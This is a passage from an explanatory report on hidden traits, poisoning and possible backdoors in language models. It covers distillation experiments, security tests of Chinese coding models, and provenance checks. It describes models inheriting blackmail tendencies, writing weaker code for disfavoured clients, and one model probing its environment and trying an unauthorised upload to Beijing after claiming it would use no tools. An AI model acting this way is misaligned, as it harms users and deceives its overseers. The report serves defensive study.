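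Both explanations also fit the contrast that Mansurov and colleagues found between benchmark knowledge, which passed through text distillation, and backdoors, which did not.

Researchers disagree about whether the effect requires a LoRA adapter. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead, and Blank and colleagues also found it only with adapters. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which used a specially trained vector to bias the teacher, reports that transfer does not require an adapter. Training all the weights may therefore reduce the risk, but it is not a reliable safeguard.

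The student's system prompt can matter even more. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues used Qwen's standard system prompt in both training and testing, and a student of a teacher model that favoured wolves named wolves in 50.4% of answers, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. When they tested the same student without a system prompt, the rate was 12.9%. A prompt that called the model ChatGPT, used in both training and testing, raised the rate as high as 97.9%. A test can therefore miss an inherited trait if its system prompt differs from the one used in training.

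### Paraphrases and filtered text

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences because few companies train a model on number sequences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love an animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. When the teacher had been told to love dolphins, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, less than 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

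The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A reviewer who read this training data would have expected the opposite result. But the teacher and student were again copies of the same model, so the experiment does not show that a student from another model family would be affected.

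Draganov and colleagues transferred a hidden preference between model families. Student models favoured a particular person, country or religion after training on a biased teacher's short answers to general questions, even when another model had filtered or paraphrased the answers. With Google's Gemma 3 as the teacher, a preference for Ronald Reagan appeared in 96% of a Qwen student's answers to questions about its favourites, 74% of a Llama student's and 6% of a newer Gemma student's. Students of an unbiased teacher never showed it.

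This transfer may not be subliminal learning in the strict sense. Arthur Conmy, whose *Open distillation of hereditary traits* reports related experiments, suspects that the filters missed ordinary associations, such as London with rain. If so, the text contained faint but meaningful clues, which would explain why student models from different families could learn from them. Either way, the filters did not stop the transfer, which is what matters to a company trying to clean its data.

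### Traits that nobody planted

Teacher models also pass on habits their developers never intended. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studied two such habits in its Gemini models. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning.) Gemini sometimes denied that the year was 2026, and it often chose blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 general prompts. The student acquired both habits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when they came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two Chinese models. The two Gemini models started from different weights, so Cloud and colleagues' theorem does not explain the transfer.

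The team next identified the prompts that seemed most relevant: 734 that led to an answer mentioning a date, and 540 that led to role-play, which seemed connected with the blackmail. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect on the corresponding habit, but keeping them and replacing the teacher's answers with the Chinese models' answers removed it. This may be because deletion leaves the student without guidance on such prompts, so it generalises from milder signs of the same habit elsewhere in the teacher's answers, though the team is not sure.

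Conmy found a similar pattern with teachers and students from different developers. Learning from a Gemma model raised the rate at which a student made by Nvidia chose blackmail from 5% to 26% of trials. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, but keeping those prompts and replacing Gemma's answers with a Qwen model's reduced the rate to 9%. Blackmail did not transfer to a smaller Qwen student. In another experiment, the same Qwen student picked up some of Gemma's tendency to express distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, and a stricter filter that deleted about twice as many answers hardly reduced this effect.

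These are informal research posts, and the blackmail results depend partly on how well the student can handle a complicated test. But in both, replacing answers worked much better than deleting them. A company can replace answers only if it knows which prompts matter and has another teacher without the habit.

### The models distilled from DeepSeek R1

In 2025, DeepSeek provided a natural test of whether distilled models inherit traits from the original model. Its reasoning model R1 refuses many questions about Chinese politics or answers them with official slogans. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning four Qwen models and two Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1.

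R1's most visible form of censorship almost disappeared in all six students. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gave them 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, having removed any that three American models classified as harmful so that ordinary safety refusals would not count. The Qwen students censored 0.26% to 0.30% of the prompts and the Llama students 0.15% to 0.25%, which is at most about 30 prompts per student. Most of those prompts were about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

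How R1 censors may help explain this. It normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it usually skips this step when it censors. When Naseh and colleagues made R1 begin reasoning on the same prompts, it fully answered 97.9% of them. Mansurov and colleagues describe the material DeepSeek used for distillation as reasoning data. Student models that learned from this data to reason before answering may have lost the censorship along with the habit of skipping that step. Naseh and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they think it plausible that the data included a few censored answers.

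More censored answers in the training data would have led to much more censorship. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 of these answers, the student gave censored answers to 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it did so for 95.5%. It also censored more answers on other sensitive subjects. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the censorship.

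*R1dacted* counted only refusals and stock answers, so a student that reasoned at length and then misstated the facts would be counted as uncensored. Conmy measured the share of documented facts that a model actively denies, which would catch such a student. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the facts in a set of questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The student, an American model called Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training.

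Conmy trained the student on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts. A filter found only four items related to China, and Conmy removed them. The student still denied about 35% of the facts. This is the clearest evidence here that a political slant can cross between model families through text that hardly mentions the subject. But it is one informal experiment on a small student, and follow-up work suggests that general political content in the data may be partly responsible. Comparing the student with the untrained Llama model also doesn't show how much of the effect came from Qwen and how much from training a small model to answer like an assistant.

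The student's own origin also matters. Conmy chose Llama because the base version of Qwen3.5-9B already showed a good deal of Chinese censorship, so a company that distils an American teacher into a Qwen student could end up with a censored model. In the R1 case, the Qwen students had slightly higher censorship rates than the Llama students, but finding out how much came from Qwen itself would require running the same test on the models before distillation. The students censored almost nothing by that study's measure, so neither R1 nor the base models can have contributed much.

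### Distillation after unlearning

Other researchers have used distillation to remove abilities from a model deliberately. Unlearning is training meant to remove a particular ability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. It usually hides the ability instead of erasing it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distilling the model after unlearning makes the removal much harder to undo.

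Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, aiming to remove its Korean afterwards, and a comparison model on the English text alone. They fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs closely matched those of the English-only one. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights had kept knowledge of Korean that no longer showed in its outputs. A third model, trained from random weights on the English-only model's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Experiments on removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction gave the same pattern.

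No company has a perfect comparison model to copy, so Lee and colleagues developed a method that does without one:

1. Use an existing unlearning technique to suppress the unwanted ability. The result is the teacher.
2. Make the student by damaging a copy of the teacher's weights: θ_student = (1 − α)θ_teacher + αβN, where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the original to discard.
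3. Train the student to match the teacher's outputs on ordinary text until it has recovered the abilities worth keeping.

A larger α makes the unwanted ability harder to bring back, but the student then needs more training to recover. At the method's strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as much as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60% to 80% as much computation as that retraining, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted.

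The results were weaker on a more realistic task, removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The treated model was slower to relearn the material, but its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training used.

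The method works because the teacher stops showing the ability before the student learns from it, so the student has little to copy. Damaging the student's weights also destroys much of what was hidden in them. If the teacher still showed the ability, distillation would pass it on.

A buyer of an unknown model cannot do that first step, unlearning, because it requires examples of the behaviour to be removed. The buyer would also need a large and varied collection of text, and enough computing power to repeat much of the original training. Using a trusted student model from another family avoids the suspect weights and requires far less text and computing power, but it does not suppress anything in the teacher.

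A buyer that knows the trait can do something similar on a small scale. Conmy wrote 660 questions about China and added a Gemma model's answers to the training data. The Llama student's rate of denying facts fell from more than 30% to about 5%. When the answers came from Qwen instead, the rate rose to 48%. Conmy compares such fixes to whack-a-mole, since they correct the chosen subject without addressing whatever caused the transfer.

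A company that cannot name the trait it wants to keep out could at least train the student on answers from several unrelated teachers, so that no one model's traits dominate. In Google DeepMind's experiments, replacing a random share of Gemini's answers reduced the student's confusion about the date roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Blackmail needed a smaller share of Gemini's answers to pass to the student than date confusion did.

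## What has been measured in released Chinese models

In the experiments described so far, the researchers usually knew which hidden behaviour to look for, because they had planted it or had already seen it in the teacher model. Researchers outside the developer don't know this about a released model, so they have to guess which details in a prompt might trigger bad behaviour, change those details and see whether the answers get worse.

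Three companies have tested Chinese models that write software by changing the client the code was for. Each reported less secure code for some clients that the Chinese government dislikes, but none found a trigger that reliably produced a particular hidden act. A fourth company, Cohere, reported that a Chinese model had tried to upload a file to Beijing, but could not explain why. All four companies sell products or services that might appeal to buyers worried about Chinese models.

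### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security software company CrowdStrike, tested the full 671-billion-parameter R1. CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the model, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have affected the answers. It wrote 50 coding tasks and a one-line system prompt telling the model that it generates code. It completed that line in 121 ways, for example with "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and sent every combination of task and wording five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, or 250 answers for each wording.

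Another language model scored the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A staff member scored 85 of them by hand, and the language model correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

R1's code was vulnerable 19% of the time when no client was named, and 27.2% of the time when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this a rise of almost 50%, but it is 43%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

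The Tibet comparison changes both the kind of client and the place. CrowdStrike's list of wordings includes industrial control systems and Tibet separately, but the company published no figure for an industrial control system outside Tibet.

Any single result could also be due to chance. If R1 treated all clients alike, two groups of 250 answers would still differ by 8.2 points or more about 3% of the time, so about four of the 120 comparisons with the baseline would show a gap that large in either direction. CrowdStrike reports that several gaps were statistically significant, but not whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The pattern across subjects that Chinese censors care about is better evidence than the Tibet figure alone, because chance is no more likely to produce gaps for those subjects than for others.

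Random mistakes by the scoring model would make a real gap look smaller. Scoring mistakes could not easily create a gap unless the scoring model marked code down for mentioning Tibet or Falun Gong.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for Uyghurs. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws in every attempt. In 35% of the attempts, R1 stored passwords with weak protection or none. R1's website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

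R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. In some cases it planned a full answer in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", although it stops only that answer and does not affect the user's system. These refusals are the clearest evidence in the study that R1's political training affects programming tasks.

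CrowdStrike ran the same prompts on two Western open models. It published how often they wrote vulnerable code when no client was named, but not how naming a client changed that rate. It also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and reports that the same biases appeared there, often more strongly, but gives no numbers. If this is right, text distillation transferred the bias in code even though it mostly did not transfer R1's censorship.

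### A failed replication

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, two researchers in the MATS programme, tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and could not. Kroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes a test of two of CrowdStrike's wordings and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers per task for each version. The three groups of 100 answers did not differ noticeably.

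A test of that size would usually miss the effect. Suppose the true rates are 19% and 27.2%, and each group has 100 independent answers:

- The standard error of the gap is √(0.19 × 0.81/100 + 0.272 × 0.728/100) ≈ 0.059.
- To count as significant at the usual 5% level, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 × 0.059 ≈ 0.116, or 11.6 points.
- The true gap is only 8.2 points, so the observed one would be large enough about 28% of the time.

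To detect the gap 80% of the time, each group would need about 410 answers:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / 0.082² ≈ 410

Kroiz also ran 282 examples from CyberSecEval 4 and again saw no difference. This public test identifies flaws with fixed rules instead of a language model's judgement. By the same calculation, it had about a 64% chance of detecting an 8.2-point gap. On further programming problems, R1 did equally well whoever the client was. It began to refuse only when the prompt linked the client to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

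The calculation applies only loosely to the replication, because the scoring model rated 85% of R1's code vulnerable even in the control group, and a 43% rise would take that rate above 100%. One commenter suspected that the scoring was too strict, but read the answers and concluded that the code really was that insecure. The tasks or the scoring must have differed a good deal from CrowdStrike's, and Kroiz notes that CrowdStrike left out many details that a replication might need. The replication therefore doesn't confirm CrowdStrike's finding, but it is only weak evidence against it.

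### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

In May 2026 Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company works on technology for the US government and sells AI evaluation services, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out. Each of the test's eight tasks was to write a program, add a feature to an existing program, or find ten flaws that the testers had put in a program. The testers used 27 versions of the system prompt. One named no client, and the others named clients ranging from a US federal agency to a local restaurant.

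Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the client was a US government agency. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose much less, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Kimi also had the lowest score overall, below Claude's, which counts against Booz Allen's statement that Chinese models produced less secure code in general. Booz Allen did not see any model insert a backdoor and says it has no proof that the flaws were intentional.

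The technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. It ran every task on every model, in English and Chinese, under all 27 forms of the prompt, which makes 5 × 8 × 2 × 27 = 2,160 combinations. On average, there was less than one scored answer for every two combinations.

Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, but does not say how many answers the 130% rise is based on, and gives no margin of error. With 15 programs in each group, a few very bad ones could produce a large rise, and the 5% rise could easily be noise. The company warns buyers that a single trial of each prompt shows very little.

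Several statements in the appendix also conflict. Booz Allen attributes the unscored runs, 70% of the total, to refusals, but on its most politically sensitive tasks the five models refused an average of 35% of the time (80%, 54%, 32%, 8% and 2%). Ordinary programming tasks should have produced fewer refusals. Many of the unscored runs may have been audits or other tests that produced no new program to score.

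For the sensitive tasks, Booz Allen wrote requests from US agencies about China and paired them with matching requests about Russia. This was a good way to test whether a model refused to help those agencies in general or only against China, but the pairing is incomplete. The appendix lists 11 prompts about China and nine about Russia. The prompts about a platform for Chinese whistleblowers and a messaging service for Uyghurs have no Russian counterpart, and the whistleblower platform is the example given with the refusal rates.

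Booz Allen also writes that the Chinese vendors refused the China version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases", and that this held for all five vendors. Neither statement can be literally true, because DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8% of the sensitive tasks, and the model from the fifth vendor, Anthropic, refused 2%. The main report also mentions a Russian defence contractor among the test personas, but the appendix lists no such persona. These discrepancies look more like careless editing than invented results, but they make it hard to know which runs support which figure.

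Comparing prompts that name a US agency with prompts that name no client cannot show whether a difference arises because the client is American or because it is a government body. Booz Allen could have separated the two effects, because one of its prompts named a Chinese central government agency, but it published no vulnerability figures for that client.

In one example from the appendix, MiniMax was asked for air-defense software and quoted in its reasoning a rule against helping with military systems. It still wrote the software, but the code referred to six packages that did not exist. The rule does not refer to any country. A model that tends to avoid military work for anyone could write poor code for the Pentagon without any preference for China.

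### Hirundo's experiment with Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo, which evaluates and modifies open-weight models for companies that use them, tested Qwen3-Coder, the model that had done worst in Booz Allen's study. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, in which users register, log in and store a private piece of text, changing only who the client was.

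Hirundo measured security better than the two earlier studies. It ran each program and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. A program counted as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded, so the results depended much less on a scoring model. Hirundo requested 190 programs for each main client and 380 for neutral ones. In a smaller test with a security instruction in the prompt, it requested 70 for the American contractor and 140 for neutral clients.

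*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, gives the results:

| What the test measured | Client | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable programs | US defence contractor: 70% | Chinese defence contractor: 59% |
| Programs that let any user read everyone's private text | Hong Kong democracy group: nearly half | Neutral client: about a third |
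| Exploitable programs, with a security instruction in the prompt | US defence contractor: 74% | Neutral client: 59% |

Luria presents the difference between 70% and 59% as a 19% higher risk. In absolute terms, it is 11 more exploitable programs per 100, on top of 59 that were exploitable anyway. Uren (2026) notes in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that anyone using this code would need other safeguards, whoever the client was.

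If both percentages refer to 190 programs, chance alone would produce a gap of 11 points or more about 2.5% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence if the researchers had chosen this one comparison in advance. But *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that Hirundo first tried 11 tasks on a small scale and chose the one with the clearest gap. If it then used only new programs, this choice could not have created the gap, but the gap on a typical task is probably smaller. If it reused any of the early programs, the evidence is weaker still. Hirundo also chose the American and Hong Kong clients as extreme cases.

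In a locally run model, only the weights could make the responses vary with the client's name, so Luria's claim to have proved that the problem is in the weights is less significant than it sounds. CrowdStrike had also run the weights directly. Luria's more interesting claim is that removing the model's political alignment removed the gaps.

Hirundo used what it calls behavioural unlearning to remove the alignment. On the company's own 500-question benchmark, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. None of the three code gaps remained statistically significant.

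A gap may still exist after it stops being statistically significant. With 190 programs for each client, a real 11-point gap would fail to reach significance about 39% of the time. A direct test of the edit's effect would compare the gap before and after the edit. The standard error of that comparison is about 7 points, so even a fall from 11 points to zero would not be significant.

In another comparison in the appendix, summarised by *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the edited model still wrote significantly weaker code for the American contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo interprets this as the effect having moved from the client's country to its type of organisation. That may be right, but it also means that part of the original gap could have come from the word "defence".

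The experiment has no control for the edit itself. Hirundo could have made the model unlearn something unrelated and repeated the test. If the gaps had shrunk then too, the political content of the training would not be the reason.

### The attempted upload to Beijing

The incident that looks most like a deliberate backdoor came from a different kind of test. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released in August. Users had downloaded the model more than three million times, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Cohere sells competing models and helps companies run them on their own machines.

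Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, as part of a Microsoft benchmark for AI security analysts. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The test environment had no outside connection, so no data left it.

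The Next Web's *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that a fresh run of the same prompt produced a correct rule. A tester would need at least 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. On a service that handles 10 million calls a week, it could happen up to 100 times a week.

To find out what had caused this behaviour, Cohere's researchers gave the model the start of its own upload command and collected hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to reach an internal address that cloud servers use to fetch temporary access keys. When the researchers added an option that saves a download to disk, Alibaba's file service and other addresses on Cohere's watchlist appeared in 23% of continuations, up from 0.5%. These percentages measure what the model does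 when given the start of a suspicious command, so they are weak evidence of how often it would start one itself.

Cohere could not tell whether Alibaba had intended the behaviour or whether it was left over from training. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), researchers quoted by TechCrunch thought the second explanation more likely. That seems right, because developers train agents on practice tasks in cloud environments, and a model trained on Alibaba's cloud might well have learned to save a file to Alibaba's storage and check that it had arrived. An attempt to steal data would also more likely have sent something valuable than a placeholder.

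The practical risk doesn't depend on the motive, because a model with a leftover habit could still send a real file to a server the user doesn't control. Finding out who owns the storage address and what it is for would help show intent, as would testing whether the model attempts uploads more often when the files are valuable.

### Official evaluations

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read. DeepSeek's models also repeated about four times as many misleading claims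 that match Chinese government positions as the American models did.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for assessments of foreign models to consider possible backdoors. CAISI's published DeepSeek tests covered ability, cost, security against hijacking and jailbreaks, and censorship. They did not include a search for hidden triggers, so they provide no evidence about whether the models contain backdoors. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, presented the results as a reason to use American AI.

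The hijacking result may matter more to many companies than an undiscovered backdoor. An attacker who can take control of an agent by writing instructions on a web page has little need to tamper with the weights. Buyers can also measure this weakness before deployment by trying known attacks, without having to guess a secret phrase.

### Political censorship and its removal

Censorship is the best-documented undisclosed or partly disclosed behaviour in Chinese models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026) tested Chinese and other models on 145 political questions. According to the summary in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the Chinese models refused more questions, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but refusal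 rates differed more between Chinese and other models than between the two languages.

The study compared existing models at one point in time, and its researchers caution that this cannot prove that Chinese regulation caused the differences.

The language of a test can change its result. In May 2025 the SpeechMap project found that open-weight Qwen3 models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less so in English, and inconsistently in Finnish. Alibaba's online Qwen-Max also returned many errors, which SpeechMap took as a sign of a separate filter on the service. A company that tests only the online version could therefore mistake the filter's effects for behaviour in the weights. Testing only in English could also lead it to underestimate how much censorship the weights contain.

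Several companies have tried to train the censorship out. The best-known attempt is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 censored subjects, gathered about 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and fine-tuned R1 on full answers. It reported that the new model answered questions on these subjects and that its reasoning was roughly as good as R1's.

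Can Rager and colleagues found in 2025 that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 answered freely at full precision, but quantization brought back some refusals in line with Chinese government positions. Nobody had designed this version to misbehave when quantized, unlike the models in quantization attacks. The fine-tuning seems to have suppressed some of its censorship without erasing it.

Newer edits have large reported effects, but their methods are less fully explained. Interpretic AI tested Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese on the 113 politically sensitive questions in the PNAS Nexus set. The original model censored 98 answers (86.7%), and the company's edited version censored four (3.5%). Interpretic describes its method only as a targeted edit to the weights and has published no paper or code. It did not say which language model judged the answers or whether a person checked any of them.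 It warns that a substantive answer may not be correct. Hirundo reports a similar fall for another Qwen model, from 89.8% to 2.8% on Hirundo's own benchmark.

These edits can change other behaviour too. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), the Chinese edition of the anoni.net article, reports that Interpretic's version refused 95 of 100 harmful requests, while the original refused all 100, and that it scored slightly lower on general tests. The article also says SpeechMap found that modified Chinese models were much less censored in English but only a little less in Chinese.

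### Planting, political training or chance

If "US defence contractor" were a backdoor trigger for exploitable code in Qwen3-Coder, the attack success rate would be 70% and the false trigger rate 59%. With the industrial control system in Tibet as the trigger in R1, the rates would be 27.2% and 19%. The backdoor in *Sleeper Cell* had rates of 99.6% and 0.7%. The effects in the Chinese models would therefore make very poor backdoors. They would leave Chinese defence contractors exposed most of the time, and the developer could not count on finding a flaw in a particular American program.

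A careful saboteur might accept that in exchange for deniability, because nobody can prosecute a developer for an 11-point difference in a bug rate. A government that scanned thousands of American programs for weaknesses would still benefit from the extra bugs. The numbers therefore don't rule out deliberate design, but Luria's description of the earlier findings as "early evidence of backdoors" goes beyond what CrowdStrike and Booz Allen found.

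CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests a form of emergent misalignment as the cause, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Developers train Chinese models to treat Falun Gong or Tibetan independence as harmful subjects. R1 may have learned a general negative association with those words, which then made its code less secure.

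This account fits the refusals in the middle of coding tasks better than it fits Booz Allen's comparison of models. If political training caused the bad code, the models that refused most should have had the largest rises in vulnerabilities. MiniMax refused most often, at 80%, but its rise was at most 20%, while Qwen3-Coder refused 54% of the time and had the 130% rise. Kimi refused 32% of the time, and its code did not get worse. Four models are too few to settle this, and refusal rate is a crude measure of political training, but these results don't show the pattern that the simplest version of the explanation predicts.

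The explanation also fits Falun Gong better than an American contractor, because Chinese developers have an obvious legal reason to train models against Falun Gong, but no rule requires them to treat every American organisation as an enemy. In the American case, the mention of defence may matter as much as the country. Prompts about military clients could also lead a model to imitate a different style of program, or to write a more complicated one and make more mistakes.

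Chance probably explains some of the individual figures, but it is a weak explanation for all of them, because three companies found differences in the same general direction using different tests. Their studies are not fully independent, since Booz Allen copied CrowdStrike's basic system prompt and Hirundo picked the model with Booz Allen's most striking result. A security company also has more reason to publish a test that found something than one that didn't. When Hirundo examined the same model with more programs and real attacks, it found a rise of 19% instead of 130%. The two figures measure different things and come from tests with different comparison clients, but dramatic first results often shrink like this in later tests.

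On present evidence, an unintended effect of training is more likely than deliberate planting. The sizes of the reported effects are uncertain enough that some of them may not exist. A better replication would use many tasks and comparisons chosen in advance. It would need about 290 programs per client to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like 70% versus 59%, and more if answers to the same task are similar.

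Testers could help to separate the explanations by requesting code for a wider range of clients, such as a French defence contractor, an American toy maker, a Chinese ministry and a tobacco company. If the model does worse work for all defence contractors, nationality isn't the cause. If it also does worse work for the tobacco company, it may write poor code for any client that it learned to associate with harm. American models might do the same. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both included the Islamic State among their test clients and tested Western models, but neither published figures on how secure those models' code for the Islamic State was. Without such figures, Booz Allen's result for Claude shows only that one American model did not write worse code for the American government.

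Some developers release a base model, from before post-training, alongside the finished assistant, so researchers could also check when the difference appears. A gap already present in the base model would point towards its training text, while one that appeared only after post-training would fit either political training or sabotage. The type of flaw might help to tell those two apart. Ordinary carelessness should produce the usual variety of mistakes, whereas a planted behaviour might repeatedly produce the same weakness, one useful to an attacker, and stop abruptly when the tester changes one word of the client's description.

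A model's written reasoning is worth reading, as Booz Allen recommends, but it is not conclusive, because the model in Cohere's report wrote that it would use no tools and then used several. The most direct evidence would be the developer's post-training data and internal instructions. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no public response from Alibaba or its Qwen team to Hirundo's or Interpretic's results, and no independent replication of either, as of 1 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that Alibaba was not immediately available to comment on Cohere's report.

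## Establishing where a model came from

A buyer who can't tell what a model will do may still be able to find out who made it and what it was made from. That information narrows down who could have put a backdoor in the weights, though it doesn't show whether there is one.

### Signatures and bills of materials

Matching hashes show that two files are identical. The buyer also has to know that the published hash came from the developer, because an intruder who replaces a model on a website can often replace the hash beside it. A digital signature deals with this. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common specification for signing models:

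1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The developer signs the list with a secret key.
3. The customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against the developer's public identity.

If anyone changes a single weight after step 2, the check fails, but the signature gives no protection against anything that happened earlier. A developer that had planted a backdoor would sign it along with the rest of the model, as would one that didn't know an outsider had poisoned its data. A signature also doesn't show that the signer trained the model, since anyone can download a model, rename it and sign it.

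Quantization changes the files, so the original signature no longer matches and the intermediary has to sign the new version. To check that the new version came from the original, a customer can download the signed original and repeat the conversion with the same software and settings.

NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025. Declarations of ancestry are much less complete. Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research finding that more than 60% of the site's models document no parent.

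An AI bill of materials is a fuller declaration of what went into a model. An analyst quoted by longform.social wants it to cover the base model, later derivatives, datasets and the place where the model runs, and to be updated continuously. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, already have fields for AI models. The list proves only that somebody made these statements, not that they are true. If the supplier signs it, a customer who later finds a false entry can show who made the claim.

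### Comparing weights

When a model has no declared parent, an examiner can look for one in the weights. Training starts from random numbers, so the thousands of hidden units in each layer end up in an arbitrary order. In two separately trained models, unit 5 of one would resemble unit 5 of the other only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in the same order.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The test pairs each unit of one model with the most similar unit of the other, then checks whether unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on. With ten units, a perfect match would occur by chance once in 10! = 3,628,800 tries.

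The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

Someone could hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the model's hidden units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches up the two models' hidden units. It still detected related models after the team retrained whole layers from scratch, and it identified which layers Meta had reused from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in a smaller one. Unlike the first test, it has no mathematical guarantee on its false positive rate, although it behaved as intended on 141 unrelated pairs.

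*modelDNA* can run on a laptop. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a roughly 15-gigabyte model and compares this sample with samples from 37 well-known base models. In a test on 13 models with documented parents, it identified the right parent every time and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. With that number of pairs, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.8%, at the 95% confidence level.

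The tool can also recover the recipe of a merged model. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights:

w ≈ α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …, where the shares αᵢ add up to 1

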